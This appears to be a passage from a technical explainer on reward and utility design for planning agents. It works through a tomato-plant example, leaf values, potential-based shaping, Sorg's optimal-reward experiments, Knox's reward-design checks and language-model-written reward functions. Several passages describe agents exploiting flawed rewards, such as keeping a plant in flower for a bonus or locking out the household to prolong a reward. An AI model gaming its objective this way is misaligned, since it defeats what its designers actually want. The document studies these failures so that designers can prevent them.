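Before adding a term, the designer can ask, "Would I still want this if the outcome never followed?" A household that wants tomatoes would have no use for a plant that flowered but never fruited, so the flower bonus fails this test. The penalty for tending passes because tending takes effort whether or not the plant fruits.

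To test a penalty, the designer can ask whether they would still mind the penalized thing if the bad outcome never followed. Suppose the utility function subtracts 1 for each yellow leaf because yellow leaves are a sign of disease. This penalty fails the test because the household doesn't care about the color of the leaves. The planner could avoid the penalty by picking off the yellow leaves while the disease spreads.

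Marklund and colleagues open their paper with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, so the designer has to find out her reasons.

The test would reject almost everything if applied strictly. The household wouldn't want fruit that nobody ate, so arriving at Fruit is itself a proxy for a good meal. This proxy works because the planner receives the 10 only once per harvest and somebody picks the fruit the next day whatever the planner does. If the function added 10 for every day the fruit stayed on the plant, a planner that could lock the garden gate would have a reason to keep the household out. A designer can reward a proxy like this, but only after checking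 that the planner can't prolong or repeat it for more reward, or reach it without what normally follows.

A sign that fails the test can still help the world model predict the outcome. Flowers, for example, are good evidence that fruit is coming. The utility function can then add 10 times the probability that the plant has reached Fruit, as in Hibbard's scheme. A plan that keeps the plant in Flower gains nothing under that function, because the model predicts that no fruit will follow.

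A term can also pass the test and still lead to bad behavior. Suppose the household does enjoy looking at the flowers, and a day of them is worth 0.5. The bonus then correctly describes what they want, but an undiscounted planner that harvests on time with a horizon of 6 never harvests with a horizon of 4.

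## Helping a short-sighted planner without changing its goal

The planner with horizon 3 never tends a plant in G1, because its plans end before the harvest and it assigns zero value to everything after that. A flower bonus gets this planner to start tending, but also rewards something the household doesn't want. The designer can instead leave the utility function unchanged and add an estimate of the utility each plan makes possible after it ends.

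### Leaf values

If we draw all the possible plans as a tree, with the present state as the root and the actions as branches, the states where the plans stop are the leaves. A leaf value $L(s)$ is an estimate of the utility still to come from a leaf. The planner adds it once, at the end of each plan:

$$U^L_H = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,u(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \;+\; \gamma^H L(s_H).$$

Sorg and colleagues trace the method to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, a game that programs can rarely search to the end.

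The ideal leaf value is the true value of the state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these are the values from 15.3 to 23.6 given earlier for the plant. Without discounting, the total reward from endless harvests is infinite, so we measure each state against the average instead. The planner can average at most 1.92 a day. Let $L(s)$ be the amount by which the future reward from $s$ exceeds a steady 1.92 a day, and set $L$ to 0 for G1. Tending in G1 earns −0.1, which is 2.02 less than the average, and leads to G2, so G2 must have a leaf value of 2.02 to offset the shortfall. The same calculation gives 4.04 for G3 and 6.06 for Flower. Fruit gets −1.92, because the planner has already received its 10 and earns nothing the next day, when somebody picks the fruit.

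The table shows what a planner with a horizon of one day calculates with these numbers.

| State | Leaf value | Score for tending | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0 | −0.1 + 2.02 = 1.92 | 0 |
| G2 | 2.02 | −0.1 + 4.04 = 3.94 | 2.02 |
| G3 | 4.04 | −0.1 + 6.06 = 5.96 | 4.04 |
| Flower | 6.06 | 9.9 − 1.92 = 7.98 | 6.06 |
| Fruit | −1.92 | no choice to make | no choice to make |

Tending scores 1.92 higher every time, which is the value lost by wasting a day. The planner therefore acts optimally although it looks only one day ahead. A planner with horizon 3 now tends too, because tending three times from G1 scores $-0.3 + 6.06 = 5.76$ and waiting throughout scores 0.

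Rough values often work, which is useful because a designer who knew the exact ones would hardly need a planner. Suppose the designer guesses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 for the five states. The one-day planner still tends in every state, because each rise in the guesses is larger than the 0.1 that tending subtracts, and the 9.9 for harvesting is more than the 3 for staying in Flower.

If the guess for Flower is 12, which is too high, a planner with a horizon of 4 or less keeps the plant in flower, as it did with the flower bonus. In Flower with horizon 4, the best plan that harvests today ends in G3 and scores $9.9 - 0.2 + 2 = 11.7$, while waiting scores 12. With horizon 5, a plan can harvest today, still end in Flower, and score $9.9 - 0.3 + 12 = 21.6$, so the planner harvests. The planner adds the mistaken 12 only once however far ahead it looks, so a longer horizon can outweigh it. Discounting also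 shrinks the mistake's effect. At $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 1 in a leaf value changes a plan's score by 0.35 at horizon 10 and by 0.005 at horizon 50.

A program can calculate leaf values instead of relying on the designer's intuition. Classical planners often solve an easier version of the problem, such as finding a route while ignoring some of the obstacles, and use its cost to estimate the remaining cost of the real problem. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, use such estimates to help a learning agent and point out two problems. The estimate is infinite in a dead end, which breaks the numerical methods that train a neural network. It also usually leaves out discounting. If the goal is ten steps away and each step costs 1, the remaining cost is 10, but an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ values it at $(1-0.9^{10})/(1-0.9)=6.5$. Even a perfect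 undiscounted estimate would be wrong for that agent, so the researchers discount the estimate first. A program can also learn leaf values from experience, as the critic in LeCun's design does.

### Bonuses that cancel

A designer may prefer to put the same help into the utilities of individual steps, for instance because the planning software has no place for a leaf value. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper gives the form of bonus that does this safely. For each step from $s$ to $s'$, the function adds

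$$\gamma L(s') - L(s).$$

The function $L$ is called a potential, by analogy with height in physics, because the agent gains when $L$ rises and loses the same amount when $L$ falls back. The method is called potential-based shaping.

To see why the bonus is safe, add it up along a plan of $H$ steps:

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma L(s_{t+1})-L(s_t)\big] &= \big[\gamma L(s_1)-L(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2L(s_2)-\gamma L(s_1)\big]+\dots\\ &= \gamma^H L(s_H)-L(s_0).\end{aligned}$$

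Each intermediate state's term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the terms for the first and last states remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

If the horizon is unlimited, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $L$ is bounded, then $\gamma^H L(s_H)$ shrinks to zero as $H$ grows, and the bonuses add up to $-L(s_0)$. This changes the total of every policy that starts from $s_0$ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, however badly $L$ is chosen. Gehring and colleagues note that the guarantee also covers undiscounted tasks if every policy is certain to reach an end state eventually. The undiscounted plant never reaches one, but the bonuses there can change a plan's total by at most $6.06+1.92=7.98$ however long it runs, so they don't affect the long-run average per day.

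At a finite horizon, the term $\gamma^H L(s_H)$ remains. The planner's total then equals the leaf-value total minus $L(s_0)$. All its plans start in the same state, so subtracting $L(s_0)$ doesn't affect its choice. Sorg and colleagues conclude that leaf values and shaping are effectively equivalent. They add that an approximate planning program could in principle respond differently to the two, though the programs they study don't.

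The guarantee therefore protects only a planner that can find the optimal policy. The bonus changes a short-sighted planner's behavior, as intended, but the change can be for the worse. For example, if the designer uses the guesses above as potentials, with 12 for Flower, the planner with horizon 4 keeps the plant in flower, just as it does when the 12 is a leaf value.

Shaping removes the loops that ordinary bonuses create. In Klassen's line of positions, the designer added 3 for each forward step, so the agent gained 1 by stepping forward and back. A potential that rises by 3 per position also subtracts 3 for each backward step, so the round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus. Similarly, a planner that can prune the plant gains nothing by entering Flower repeatedly if it loses the flower bonus whenever the plant leaves Flower.

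### The same numbers as daily utility

Suppose a designer calculates the five leaf values and enters them as ordinary utilities, so that the planner receives 6.06 for every day that ends in Flower. This confuses reward with value, as the flower bonus did. The table shows the size of the effect by comparing this utility function with the original and the shaped one, without discounting.

| What happens that day | Original utility | With shaping | With values as daily utility |
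|---|---|---|---|
| Tend in G1 | −0.1 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Tend in G2 | −0.1 | 1.92 | 3.94 |
| Tend in G3 | −0.1 | 1.92 | 5.96 |
| Tend in Flower | 9.9 | 1.92 | 7.98 |
| Somebody picks the fruit | 0 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Average over the full cycle | 1.92 | 1.92 | 3.96 |
| Wait in Flower | 0 | 0 | 6.06 |

Shaping spreads the harvest's utility evenly over the days that lead to it. Each day of the best plan earns 1.92, and each wasted day earns nothing. If the state values were used directly as daily utility, staying in Flower would earn 6.06 a day and the full cycle 3.96, so a planner with a long horizon would stop harvesting. The shaped function differs only in subtracting the value of the state the plant leaves. When the plant stays in Flower, it leaves and enters the same state, so the two values cancel.

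A planner with horizon 1 harvests on time even with the faulty function. Its plans have only one state after the present one, so adding a number for every state is the same as adding it only for the last, and its scores match the leaf-value table. With horizon 2, the planner in Flower scores harvesting today at 7.98 and harvesting tomorrow at $6.06+7.98=14.04$. It therefore waits, makes the same choice the next day, and never harvests.

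### Giving the agent a different function on purpose

The one-day planner with the faulty function does everything the household could ask, although its function misstates what the household wants. Sorg, Singh and Lewis's optimal reward problem, introduced earlier, allows this because the designer looks for whichever function makes a particular agent in a particular environment score highest by the designer's own measure. Sorg (2011) shows in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that if the designer's own function is among the candidates, the best candidate does at least as well as that function.

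In Sorg's first demonstration, the agent learns by trial and error instead of planning. It lives on a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another, and the designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. The agent easily learns to eat worms, but it needs about 12,000 steps to learn to catch fish, because it must carry a worm past several barriers without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward function for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, so the best function rewarded worms and heavily penalized fish. From 26,000 steps upwards, the best function rewarded fish and penalized worms. When the designer's own preferences were used as the reward, the agent began to fish only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps.

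Sorg then tested planners in a small maze with three dead-end corridors. A worm appears at the end of one corridor and moves to another when the agent eats it. A planner sometimes has to look eight steps ahead to find the worm. If its horizon is too short to reach the worm, it rates all its actions equally and wanders at random. Sorg added a bonus of $1-1/c$ for each action, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. The bonus doesn't depend on where the worm is, but it makes the planner search the corridors systematically, which brings worms within its horizon. The tuned bonus helped at intermediate horizons, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of look-ahead. It didn't help at horizons of 8 or more.

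The same bonus also helped a planner that had an unlimited horizon but couldn't see the worm from a distance. With the designer's function alone, this planner kept returning to one empty corridor and ate about 0.009 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 6 for an agent acting at random. With the tuned function, it ate 74.5. A planner that tracked the worm's possible locations ate 115.3, so the bonus made up for much of the missing memory but not all.

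### Why step utilities can do more than leaf values

Shaping is one way of changing the utilities of steps, so step utilities can give any help that leaf values can. Sorg and colleagues prove that leaf values can't give all the help that step utilities can. Suppose two plans share a start state and an end state but pass through different states in between. A leaf value adds the same number to both plans, because it depends only on where they end, while step utilities can add different numbers.

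Suppose a planner has to carry a tray of seedlings from the shed to the greenhouse. The path takes 2 units of effort and the lawn takes 1. On the lawn, there is a 50% chance that the tray tips over and the seedlings, worth 10, are lost, but the planner's model leaves this out. In the model, both plans end with the seedlings in the greenhouse, so no leaf value can stop the planner from crossing the lawn. If the designer subtracts 3 for stepping onto the lawn, the lawn scores −4 and the path scores −2, so the planner takes the path. The path is also better by the true expected scores, which are −6 for the lawn and −2 for the path.

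This advantage depends on the planner having some weakness other than a short horizon. If a planner has an accurate model and calculates every expected return exactly, using the true values as leaf values already corrects the whole problem, and Sorg and colleagues point out that no step utilities can do better. But planners for large problems can't calculate exactly, and they make mistakes well before the leaves.

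One such planner, Sparse Sampling, considers every action but draws only a few possible results of each from the model. This makes its estimates noisy, and the highest of several noisy estimates is, on average, too high. For example, suppose two actions each yield 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the planner estimates each from two draws. Both actions are worth 0.5, but the higher of the two estimates averages 0.69. The planner takes the highest estimate at every level of the tree, so the errors build up as it looks further ahead.

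Another, called UCT, saves computation by simulating whole sequences one at a time. At each step it favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Its estimate for an action is the average return of all the simulations that included it, even early ones that made poor choices afterwards. If the planner steps toward the goal and then falls into a pit in simulation, the fall lowers its estimate for the good first step. Sorg and colleagues call this search control bias, and it disappears as the number of simulations grows.

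### The Marble Maze experiments

Sorg and colleagues tested both planners in random 5×5 mazes with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. The designer receives a reward of 1 each time the agent reaches the goal. The agent returns to the start after reaching the goal or falling into a pit. In the Sparse Sampling test, each move has a one-in-five chance of sending the agent sideways instead.

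They compared two ways of helping the planner. A program tuned either a leaf value for each square or a utility for every combination of square, action and next square, starting in both cases from the designer's function. They also tried leaf values learned by a standard trial-and-error method, and the exact values of the squares.

| | Sparse Sampling | UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Fail one time in five | Always succeed |
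| Sampling | 2 results per action | 100 simulated sequences |
| Horizons | 1 to 4 | 1 to 15 |
| Mazes averaged | 100 | 50 |
| Step utilities | Near-optimal at every horizon | Near-optimal at every horizon |
| Leaf values | Exact values did better at horizon 1 than at 3 | Tuned values did better at horizon 5 than at 15 |

Both planners did better the further they looked ahead when they used only the designer's function, but with leaf values, looking further could make them worse. Good leaf values already account for the value of what happens after the plan ends, whatever the horizon, so extra steps add little except more sampling errors. In the UCT test, tuned leaf values also beat the exact ones at horizon 5, because exact values assume optimal behavior and exact calculation, and this planner could not achieve either.

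The size of the advantage for step utilities is less certain. In the Sparse Sampling test, the leaf values that the tuning program found did worse than those learned by trial and error. The program therefore hadn't found the best leaf values, and poor tuning may explain some of the step utilities' advantage. A table of step utilities also has many more adjustable numbers than a table of leaf values.

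Sorg's thesis removes this second difference in the board game Othello, which has roughly $10^{28}$ states. Both kinds of function scored the pieces using the same 64 weights, one for each square. Leaf values applied the score at the end of the simulated sequence, while step utilities added it after every move. The program tuned the weights for a UCT planner over 50,000 games against an opponent that looked equally far ahead but had only the rules for winning. At horizon 2 the step utilities had no advantage. At horizon 16 they beat all the leaf values. At horizon 32 the best results of the two kinds were statistically indistinguishable. Sorg suggests this may be because 100 simulations are too few for sequences that long.

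Scoring pieces after every move won more games at horizon 16, even though Sutton and Barto warn against it in their advice about chess. But the program had adjusted the weights according to the games this planner won, rather than using a designer's guess about which squares are good.

### How the tuning works

Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe the tuning program in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. It runs while the agent acts. The planner chooses its actions with some randomness, favouring those with high scores. After each action, the program calculates how a small change in each parameter of the utility function would have changed the probability of that action, and it keeps a running average of the results. When the designer's own reward arrives, the program moves the parameters in the direction that makes the recent actions more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward.

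They tested it in a version of the three-corridor maze where moves sometimes fail and the worm is never more than six steps away. Tuning helped planners that looked less than six steps ahead and made no difference at six. They then gave the planners a false model with no walls between the corridors. With a separate parameter for every observation and action, planners at each tested horizon still eventually performed optimally, but learning took more than ten times as long.

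This is possible because such a function can make up for any model, however bad. Let $C(o,a)$ be any scores that the designer would like the planner to give to action $a$ after observation $o$, and let $T$ be its model. If the utility is

$$R(o,a)=C(o,a)-\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\,\max_{a'}C(o',a'),$$

a planner with an unlimited horizon calculates exactly the scores $C$. The sum subtracts in advance whatever the model will add. But a function like this no longer describes a goal. It contains a complete list of what to do, like the function $u_\pi$ that made a twitching robot optimal, and the planner's calculations merely recover the list. Sorg regards this flexibility as an advantage, since the designer can choose how much to specify as a goal and how much as behavior. The cost is that a function near the list-of-behavior end gives little guidance in any situation that the tuning didn't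 cover.

Tuning also requires receiving the designer's true reward from the real environment, over tens of thousands of steps in these tests. A household that can recognise a good harvest but can't write a function for it would have to supply that reward by hand. If the program tunes against a written objective that contains a mistake, such as leaving out the price of shop-bought plants, the planner will get better at exploiting the mistake.

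### Changing the planner or its surroundings

Leaf values and tuned step utilities behave differently when engineers lengthen the planner's horizon. In the plant example, exact leaf values lead to the same choices at every horizon, and with discounting, bounded errors matter less as the horizon grows. Step utilities tuned for one horizon come with no such guarantee at another. For the one-day planner, the shaped function and the one that uses values as daily utility both solve the optimal reward problem perfectly, because both yield 1.92 a day by the household's measure. They perform equally well until engineers raise the horizon to 2, which they might do after installing a faster computer.

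Leaf values can still become outdated when the objective or the environment changes. Suppose the price of tomatoes collapses again and the designer lowers the 10 for a harvest to 0.2 but forgets to recalculate the leaf values. The one-day planner still tends the plant through the growing days, because the old values rise from G1 to Flower. In Flower, it scores harvesting at $0.1-1.92=-1.82$ and waiting at 6.06, so it keeps waiting. It has lost 0.3 on a crop no longer worth growing. Without discounting, a longer horizon wouldn't prevent this loss. At any horizon of 3 or more, a plan that tends three times from G1 and then leaves the plant in Flower scores $-0.3+6.06=5.76$, against 0 for never tending. Tending later would score the same, but this planner breaks ties by acting sooner.

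Sorg argues that step utilities should carry over to new environments better than leaf values, because the planner combines them with its model of the new environment. A table of leaf values has the old environment built into it. His evidence comes from two small worlds in which the planner's model misses something. In the Dark Room, the planner can't tell apart two squares in the middle, and it keeps walking in and out on the same side. In Windy World, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and the model doesn't connect the wind's direction with the worm's position. The tuned functions reward eating, add a little for actions the agent has rarely tried, and subtract heavily for steps the model has recently predicted badly. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

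| Function | Dark Room | Windy World |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's own | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Tuned in the Dark Room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Tuned in Windy World | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best possible while avoiding the trouble spot | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each tuned function worked almost as well in the other world as in its own. Sorg calls this a small and preliminary illustration, and the two worlds are very similar, since both are grids with a worm to find, one trouble spot and a longer way around it. A table of utilities for the squares of one Marble Maze would be useless in another maze with pits in different places.

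These functions transferred because they contain a term for the planner's own prediction errors and none for particular squares. Such a term also adapts when the planner improves. If engineers gave the planner a model that predicted the Dark Room correctly, the errors there would average about zero and the penalty would almost vanish, so the planner could walk through. By contrast, the fixed penalty of 3 for stepping onto the lawn would remain even after the lawn was paved and the model had learned that crossing it was safe. The planner would keep taking the path, wasting a unit of effort on every trip, until the designer removed the penalty.

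## Checking a written utility function before and after the planner runs

A faulty utility function, such as one with a penalty that has outlived its purpose, produces no error message. The planner runs normally and reports high scores, because it calculates them with the same faulty function. A designer can look for faults in four steps: ranking some whole histories by hand, working out the exchange rates that the weights imply, looking for loops that earn utility, and running the planner to see what it does.

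*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks of this kind and applies them to reward functions for self-driving cars. The team reviewed 19 publications and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to their authors. The cars learned by trial and error, but the checks apply equally to a planner's cost function. Failing any of the first four checks in the table reveals a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning. The totals differ because some publications gave too little information for some checks.

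| What the check looks for | Result for the driving functions |
|---|---|
| Bonuses for helpful-looking behavior, with no guarantee that they are safe | 13 of 19 publications have such bonuses, and none of the 8 studied closely discusses a guarantee |
| Histories in the wrong order | 7 of 9 functions rank a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 functions accept more crashes than a drunk teenage driver causes |
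| Loopholes that the agent learns to use | No catastrophic ones, one mild case |
| Missing outcomes | No count |
| Outcomes that count twice | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 publications |

### Ranking whole histories

Most people can't assign consistent scores to histories, but they can often tell which of two is better. The designer picks two histories that everyone involved would rank the same way, adds up the utilities along each, and checks that the better one has the higher total. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked.

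Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example of a plausible function that scores a crash above staying parked. The function adds 1 for each step of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash, so a car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes scores 3, while the parked car scores 0. Seven of the nine published functions had the same fault, although one of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash does no real harm.

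The next table applies the check to the flower bonus, the extra utility $w$ for each day that ends with the plant in Flower. It lists four ways to spend 20 days starting from G1, with the household's favorite first. The household throws the plant away after the 20 days.

| History | Score at $w=3$ | Score at $w=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest every five days | 50.4 | 38.44 |
| Harvest once, then stop tending | 12.6 | 9.61 |
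| Never tend | 0 | 0 |
| Bring the plant into flower and keep it there | 53.7 | −0.12 |

At $w=3$, comparing the first and last histories shows the fault. The last one scores highest, but the household likes it least because it takes three days of tending and yields no tomatoes. The function ranks the other three histories correctly, so a designer who compared only those would find nothing wrong. A gardener would also think of those three first, because every flower in them leads to a harvest.

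The length of the histories matters too. Over ten days, harvesting twice scores 25.2 and keeping the plant in flower scores 23.7, so the same comparison would not reveal a problem.

Comparing two failures works better. Suppose a frost kills the plant after three days. The household would rather not have tended it, but at $w=3$ three days of tending score 2.7 and three days of waiting score 0. This comparison applies the earlier question, "Would I still want this if the outcome never followed?", to two histories. The frost is necessary because a living plant in flower can still produce a harvest, and the household would be right to value that.

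At $w=0.01$ the function ranks all four histories correctly. Comparing histories would reveal such a small bonus only if the frost came after at least 33 days, and few designers would think of that comparison.

### Measuring the agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this check into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks pairs of histories, the function ranks the same pairs, and the coefficient is

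$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the function put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In their example, a function gives a successful drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of crashing then has an expected score of $9-5=4$, so the function ranks it above the parked car, while most people would rank it below. The four options form six pairs, of which the person and the function agree on five, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6=0.67$. This is fairly high even though the one disagreement would put a car on the road that crashes on one trip in ten, because the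 coefficient depends only on how many disagreements there are, not on how serious they are.

The coefficient also depends heavily on which histories the designer includes. The four plant histories at $w=3$ form six pairs, three in the right order and three in the wrong order, so the coefficient is 0. Without the last history, it is 1.

The designer should also either compare histories that start from the same state or leave out potential-based shaping. Over an unlimited horizon, this shaping subtracts a number that depends on where a history starts, so it can reverse the order of two histories with different starts. Muslimani and colleagues prove that their coefficient stays the same under every such shaping bonus only if the histories in each pair start in the same way.

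Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own performance measure, so it was probably more consistent than a real person's would be.

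Choosing between two finished functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. Agents trained with the resulting functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not. The two groups had only six and five people, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Seeing the coefficient didn't save much work either, since participants who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

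### Computing exchange rates

A utility function can rank every certain outcome correctly and still lead the agent to take unacceptable risks, as the example of the car with a 10% chance of crashing showed. The designer can find such faults by dividing one weight by another. Knox's slides include a published driving function that adds 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle and subtracts 10 for a collision, so twenty overtakings offset one collision. It also adds up to 1 per step for speed, so ten steps at top speed also offset one.

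To express such a rate as a risk, take a bad outcome $A$, a safe default $B$ and a good outcome $C$, and find the probability $p$ of the good outcome at which the function scores the gamble and the default equally:

$$G(B)=p\,G(C)+(1-p)\,G(A),$$

where $G$ is the total utility of a history. One of the two functions that correctly rank a crash below staying parked adds 1 for getting through an intersection and subtracts 10 for a collision. If we ignore its small penalty for each step, $0=p-10(1-p)$, so $p=10/11$. The function scores driving above staying parked even for a car that crashes on one trip in twelve.

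Knox and colleagues converted these probabilities into kilometres per crash and compared them with rough estimates for American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine functions scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

One objection is that a heavy crash penalty could teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a reasonably good driver, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. The final function should still reflect the risk people accept, however well the agent drives. The objection is weaker for a planner with an accurate model, because the planner doesn't need to crash to learn that crashing is bad. If its model predicts it can't drive safely, it should stay parked.

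For the plant, a flower bonus of 3 makes a harvest worth only 3.3 days of flowers, and no household that wants tomatoes would accept that trade. A bonus of $w=0.01$ makes a harvest worth 1,000 days of flowers, which looks harmless.

The written weights may also differ from the ones that affect the agent's choices:

- Some learning programs limit every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of a million for a collision counts the same as a penalty of 1.
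- Two terms can measure the same thing. A penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both count the damage to the car.
- Discounting changes the rate between events at different times. At ten decisions a second and $\gamma=0.99$, a crash one minute ahead counts for about 0.24% of a crash now.

### Looking for loops

Exchange rates compare single events, but an agent can repeat an event, as the circling bicycle and boat did. If the model is small, a program can list every loop and calculate each loop's average utility per day. The table shows the results for the plant, including the "prune" action that removes the flowers.

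| Loop | Days | Average at $w=3$ | Average at $w=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in a growing state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait in Flower | 1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Prune, then tend back into Flower | 2 | 1.4 | −0.095 |
| Grow, harvest and start again | 5 | 2.52 | 1.92 |

At $w=3$, waiting in Flower scores higher than the full cycle, so the designer can see the fault before running anything. At $w=0.01$, the full cycle scores much higher than waiting.

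A simpler rule for a task that is supposed to end is that, without discounting, every loop should lose utility. The bonus for forward steps on Klassen's line of positions broke this rule. Knox's slides include a function that satisfies it by subtracting 1 for every move until the agent reaches a goal on a grid, so the total measures the time taken.

Another function in the slides subtracts 1 only for moves that don't approach the goal. No loop gains anything, so the function passes the check, but the designer still has to know which moves are right. If somebody moves the goal, the function still penalizes moves that don't approach the old location.

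### Running the planner at several horizons

A flower bonus of 0.01 would probably pass all three checks. The designer would find the problem only by running the planner at certain horizons. The table shows what an undiscounted planner starting from G1 does with this bonus.

| Horizon | First plan | What the planner actually does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Wait every day | Never tends the plant |
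| 4 | Tend three times, then harvest | Keeps the plant in flower |
| 5 | Tend three times, wait a day, then harvest | Keeps the plant in flower |
| 6 | Tend three times, wait two days, then harvest | Harvests every five days |

At horizon 4, the first plan is exactly what the household wants, but the planner never completes it. At horizon 6, the planner harvests on time even though its first plan wastes two days. The designer therefore has to let the planner act and replan for many days, and read the later plans as well as the first.

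The scores alone would be misleading, because the planner with horizon 4 keeps predicting a harvest that it never collects. A log comparing predicted returns with utility received would quickly show this.

To find the cause of bad behavior, Knox and colleagues suggest making the smallest change to the history that removes the behavior, then scoring both versions. Suppose the planner has kept the plant in flower for most of 20 days. In the edited version, it harvests once on the fourth day, brings the plant back into flower and leaves it there. At $w=3$ the original scores 53.7 and the edited version 51.3, so the function itself rewards the bad behavior. At $w=0.01$ the scores are −0.12 and 9.44. Here the function ranks the two histories as the household would, and the planner misbehaves only because its horizon is too short to include the loss from waiting.

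### When designers tune by trial and error

Many designers skip the first three steps and run the agent, adjusting the numbers until it behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. A function designed this way may overfit to the agent that the designer tested and work badly with another.

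Booth and colleagues tested whether the ranking of reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty depends on the discount factor and the learning algorithm. They trained agents with each of 5,196 reward functions, once at $\gamma=0.99$ and once at $\gamma=0.8$, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they compared four learning algorithms using 107 functions, most correlations between algorithms were also close to zero, and the highest was 0.25.

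These agents learned by trial and error, so some of the differences may reflect how quickly each one learned. A planner doesn't have that problem, but engineers may later change its horizon or discount factor.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward function for the same task. Twenty-five of the final functions were correct when food and water were close together, but only 14 were also correct when they were far apart. Of those 25 experts, 22 had tried several functions, and 15 of the 22 had discarded one that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

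The most common cause of error was scoring each situation by how good it seemed, which 83% of the experts did. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these scores, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step, even though the order of the scores looks sensible. Like the flower bonus, this function lets the agent earn utility from a means to the goal without ever reaching the goal. Adding up the utility for a hundred steps of drinking would have revealed the mistake.

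Watching the agent is still useful. Knox and colleagues recommend using its behavior to correct how the function measures results, or to adjust a separate shaping bonus, but not to change the main function just because doing so makes one agent perform better.

### Utility functions written by language models

Language models can write utility functions from plain-language descriptions. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to set the parameters of a reward function, and a real-time planner, MuJoCo MPC, then chose the robot's movements. Users could see the result immediately and ask for corrections. On a real robot arm, the system produced skills such as pushing objects without gripping them.

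Eureka, also from 2023, automated trial and error for agents that learn. A language model reads a task description and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions. The system trains an agent with each one, keeps the function whose agent does best, and gives the model training statistics so it can write improved versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a run in which Eureka wrote eight functions for a robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the initial code checks, but the success rates of the resulting agents ranged from 0% to 89%.

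Newer systems differ mainly in how they search and how they check the results:

- CARD (2025) stores histories from earlier rounds and tests whether a new function ranks successes above failures before training an agent with it.
- REvolve (2025) maintains several groups of functions and improves them in parallel. In its original form, people compare the agents' behavior.
- RDA (2026) shows images of the agent's behavior to a vision-language model, which rates how well it completed the task.

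CARD's test automates the ranking of histories and has the same weakness as ranking them by hand. It would catch the flower bonus only if the stored failures included a plant left in flower for long enough.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published systems, each given the same amount of training. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did best on the fourth, which uses a simulated humanoid robot. The researchers then made a few simple changes to RDA, such as keeping the best version of an agent from any point in training. The two resulting systems, ERA-S and ERA-U, ranked first and second across all 21 tasks. ERA-U relies on a vision-language model's ratings and has no access to the benchmark score.

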